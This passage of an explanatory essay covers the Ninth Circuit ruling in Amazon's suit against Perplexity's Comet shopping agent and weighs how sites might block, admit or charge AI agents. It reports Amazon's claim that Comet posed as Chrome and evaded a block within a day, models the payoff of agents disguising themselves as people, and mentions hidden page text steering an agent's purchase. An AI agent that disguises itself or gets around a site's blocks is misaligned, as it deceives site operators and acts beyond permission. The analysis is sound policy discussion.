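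2. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system. The user's browser entered Amazon's system, and Perplexity's servers never contacted it directly. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions is not entry.
3. *Power Ventures* doesn't settle the matter, because the court in that case mostly discussed authorisation and took access for granted.
4. Where a criminal law is truly ambiguous, courts must choose the reading that favours the defendant. Amazon's reading could also have made criminals of its own customers, for helping Perplexity to get in.

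The California law defines access more broadly, but it also concerns the person who gains or causes access, so that claim was likely to fail too. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, reasoning that if the Assistant made shopping worse, users would blame the Assistant they had chosen. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains this reasoning in full.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

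### What the court left open

The opinion is deliberately narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They decided only what "access" meant on the facts before them, and did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws for what the Assistant does.

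The decision also depends on the fact that Comet runs on the user's computer. Many other agents use a browser on their company's servers, which contact the shop directly. A court could decide that such a company does access the site, even though the user types the same request and gets the same groceries. This distinction is odd, since the company's model decides where to click in both designs. But it follows from a law about breaking into computers, which was never meant to settle who is responsible for a purchase.

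The judges said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could therefore close the account of a customer who sends an agent, or sue for breach of contract, though few orders would be worth a lawsuit.

The decision does not require a site to admit an agent. Amazon lost a request for a court order against Perplexity, but it kept the right to build its own barriers. It blocked Muse within two weeks after the court refused to rehear the case.

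If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon could in theory bring the hacking claim against the user, as the law professor Eric Goldman suggests in comments on McCarthy's article. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to make criminals of people who shop with an AI browser, but they did not rule on a case against a user. They also did not decide whether a customer still has permission to enter after the agent gets around a block Amazon has set up.

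Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. RMG seems to have helped its customers get past Ticketmaster's defences by sending their requests through many network addresses. Courts may come to treat an agent company as the visitor to a site if it does enough for its users. That test would be fairer than asking whose computer sent the request, but its outcomes would be much harder to predict.

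### The user's tool or the site's visitor

Perplexity argues that an agent is the user's tool. In its reply to Amazon, part of which Sneos (2025) reposted, it wrote that its Assistant visits a site with the user's "credentials", "permissions" and "rights", and that companies may not discriminate between users based on which AI they choose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that the user, not Perplexity, operates the tool. It and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, filed a joint brief supporting Perplexity.

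The comparison with a browser is persuasive when an agent is reading pages. People already use software that enlarges text, translates pages or hides advertisements, and they don't normally need the site's approval. A person who can't manage a complicated page may need an agent for the same reason someone else needs a screen reader.

The comparison with a browser is weaker for buying and posting. Unlike a browser, an agent can choose which camera to order, and hidden text on a page could make it order a different one. The Assistant also sends screenshots of the page to another company, and when the user is logged in, these may show addresses and past orders. The user can consent to that, but the shop may have to deal with the complaints if the screenshots leak.

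The comparison also doesn't support Perplexity's claim that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you", since browsers normally identify themselves by name. Someone can believe that an agent is the user's tool and still want it to identify itself, so that a bank can ask for confirmation before the agent empties an account.

Amazon prefers to compare agents with businesses such as food delivery apps, which work with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which work with airlines. It says that agents have "the same obligations", according to CX Today's *Amazon Sues Perplexity for Allegedly Misusing Its AI Shopping Tool*. The comparison fits an agent company that takes a commission or steers users towards certain products, but it fits less well when the user chose the product and the agent only fills in the form.

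When an agent goes wrong, the site bears costs such as refunds, fraud checks and customer service calls. These costs are good reasons to limit what agents may do, but they don't justify every block, because a site can also cite security when it mainly wants to protect its advertising or keep out a rival's assistant. One rough test is whether the site holds its own agent, or a paying partner's, to the same safety rules. Yelp openly makes payment the condition for access, and Neely describes its position as a matter of price rather than principle.

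The size of the site also matters. A person whose agent can't post on one forum can use another forum or type the comment by hand, but if every large bank refuses agents, a customer who depends on an agent has no alternative. According to Goldman, sites need the power to repel attacks but tend to claim more of it than they need, and people can't check the terms of every site they visit.

### Whether blocking rewards disguise

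If sites block agents that identify themselves, an agent gains by pretending to be a person. Suppose 60% of sites admit a declared agent and 15% catch a disguised one. In 100 attempts, the declared agent gets in 60 times and the disguised one 85 times. The disguised agent gets 25 more visits but is caught 15 times, so declaring the agent is better for its operator only if each detection loses the operator more than about 1.7 further visits.

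A company with a reputation has much more to lose, because Cloudflare can withdraw a bot's trusted status across its whole network. Lee and Becker call this "a deterrent with teeth", but it doesn't deter operators whose bots have no such status.

The best evidence that agents are worse off when they identify themselves is Wang and colleagues' test, in which Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, an agent that does so. The test shows that disguise helps agents avoid a full block, but not that blocking makes operators disguise their agents.

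Perplexity's Comet is the best-documented case of an agent that may have been disguised to avoid a block. Amazon (2025) wrote in its warning letter that Comet had presented itself as Google Chrome, and that when Amazon blocked it in August 2025, Perplexity released a version that got around the block within 24 hours. This is Amazon's account, written before a lawsuit. Nobody disputes that Perplexity declined to mark the Assistant's requests, although Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that browsers and privacy tools leave out such marks every day. The order of events also leaves Perplexity's motive unclear. Comet looked like Chrome before Amazon's first technical block but after Amazon had refused permission, so Perplexity may have been avoiding a block it expected or acting on its belief that agents needn't declare themselves.

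Meta reacted differently. About three weeks after Amazon blocked Muse, Meta began signing a small number of Muse's requests and made agreements with other retailers. It could offer those retailers many customers, which a small operator can't. Blocking may therefore push large companies towards agreements and small ones towards disguise. Two companies are too few to establish that, and a better test would compare how many agents declare themselves on sites that block them and on sites that don't.

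### Between admitting and refusing

A site has at least four ways to admit agents on limited terms instead of turning them away, and they solve different problems.

| Option | Prevents unwanted purchases | Protects income from advertisements or data | Limits comment spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate interface for agents | If it caps what an agent can do | If the site charges for it | If it offers no way to post |
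| Reading without posting or buying | Yes | No | Yes |
| Confirmation by the user | Mostly | No | By using up a person's time |
| Payment | No | Yes | If the fee is more than a post earns |

A separate interface gives agents plain data and a fixed list of permitted actions, so the site doesn't have to guess who is clicking. A bank could offer one that shows balances but can't send money. Such an interface costs money to build, and the site decides what goes into it. If agents find fewer products or higher prices there, they will go back to the ordinary pages and pretend to be people.

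Read-only access is simpler, because the server only has to reject orders and comments from declared agents. Delta could let an agent compare flights but require the passenger to make the booking. The same rule would be useless to Yelp, because its product is its reviews and an agent can take those just by reading them.

Asking the user for confirmation lets the agent do more of the task. For example, the agent can fill the basket and leave the user to approve the order. The request must reach the user by a route the agent doesn't control, such as a passkey prompt on a phone, or the agent can approve the order itself. People who have to approve every step will soon stop reading what they approve, so a site should require approval only for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

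Requiring a person to approve each comment would also make spam more expensive. At $2 an hour, a worker who takes ten seconds per approval costs the spammer about 0.56 cents per comment. Fluent spam earned 0.5 cents per attempt in the earlier example, so the approval alone would make it unprofitable. An honest user would also spend ten seconds on each approval, but only once or twice a day.

Charging per page means that agents that fetch the most pages pay the most. At a tenth of a cent per page, an agent that opens 20 pages to answer a question costs its user two cents, while a crawler that fetches a million pages owes $1,000. Anyone with a payment card can pay a small automatic fee like this. A licence that each operator has to negotiate favours the largest AI companies, and a student who has built an agent at home is unlikely to get one. Charging for access doesn't protect a bank, because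 an agent that has paid can still send money to the wrong person.
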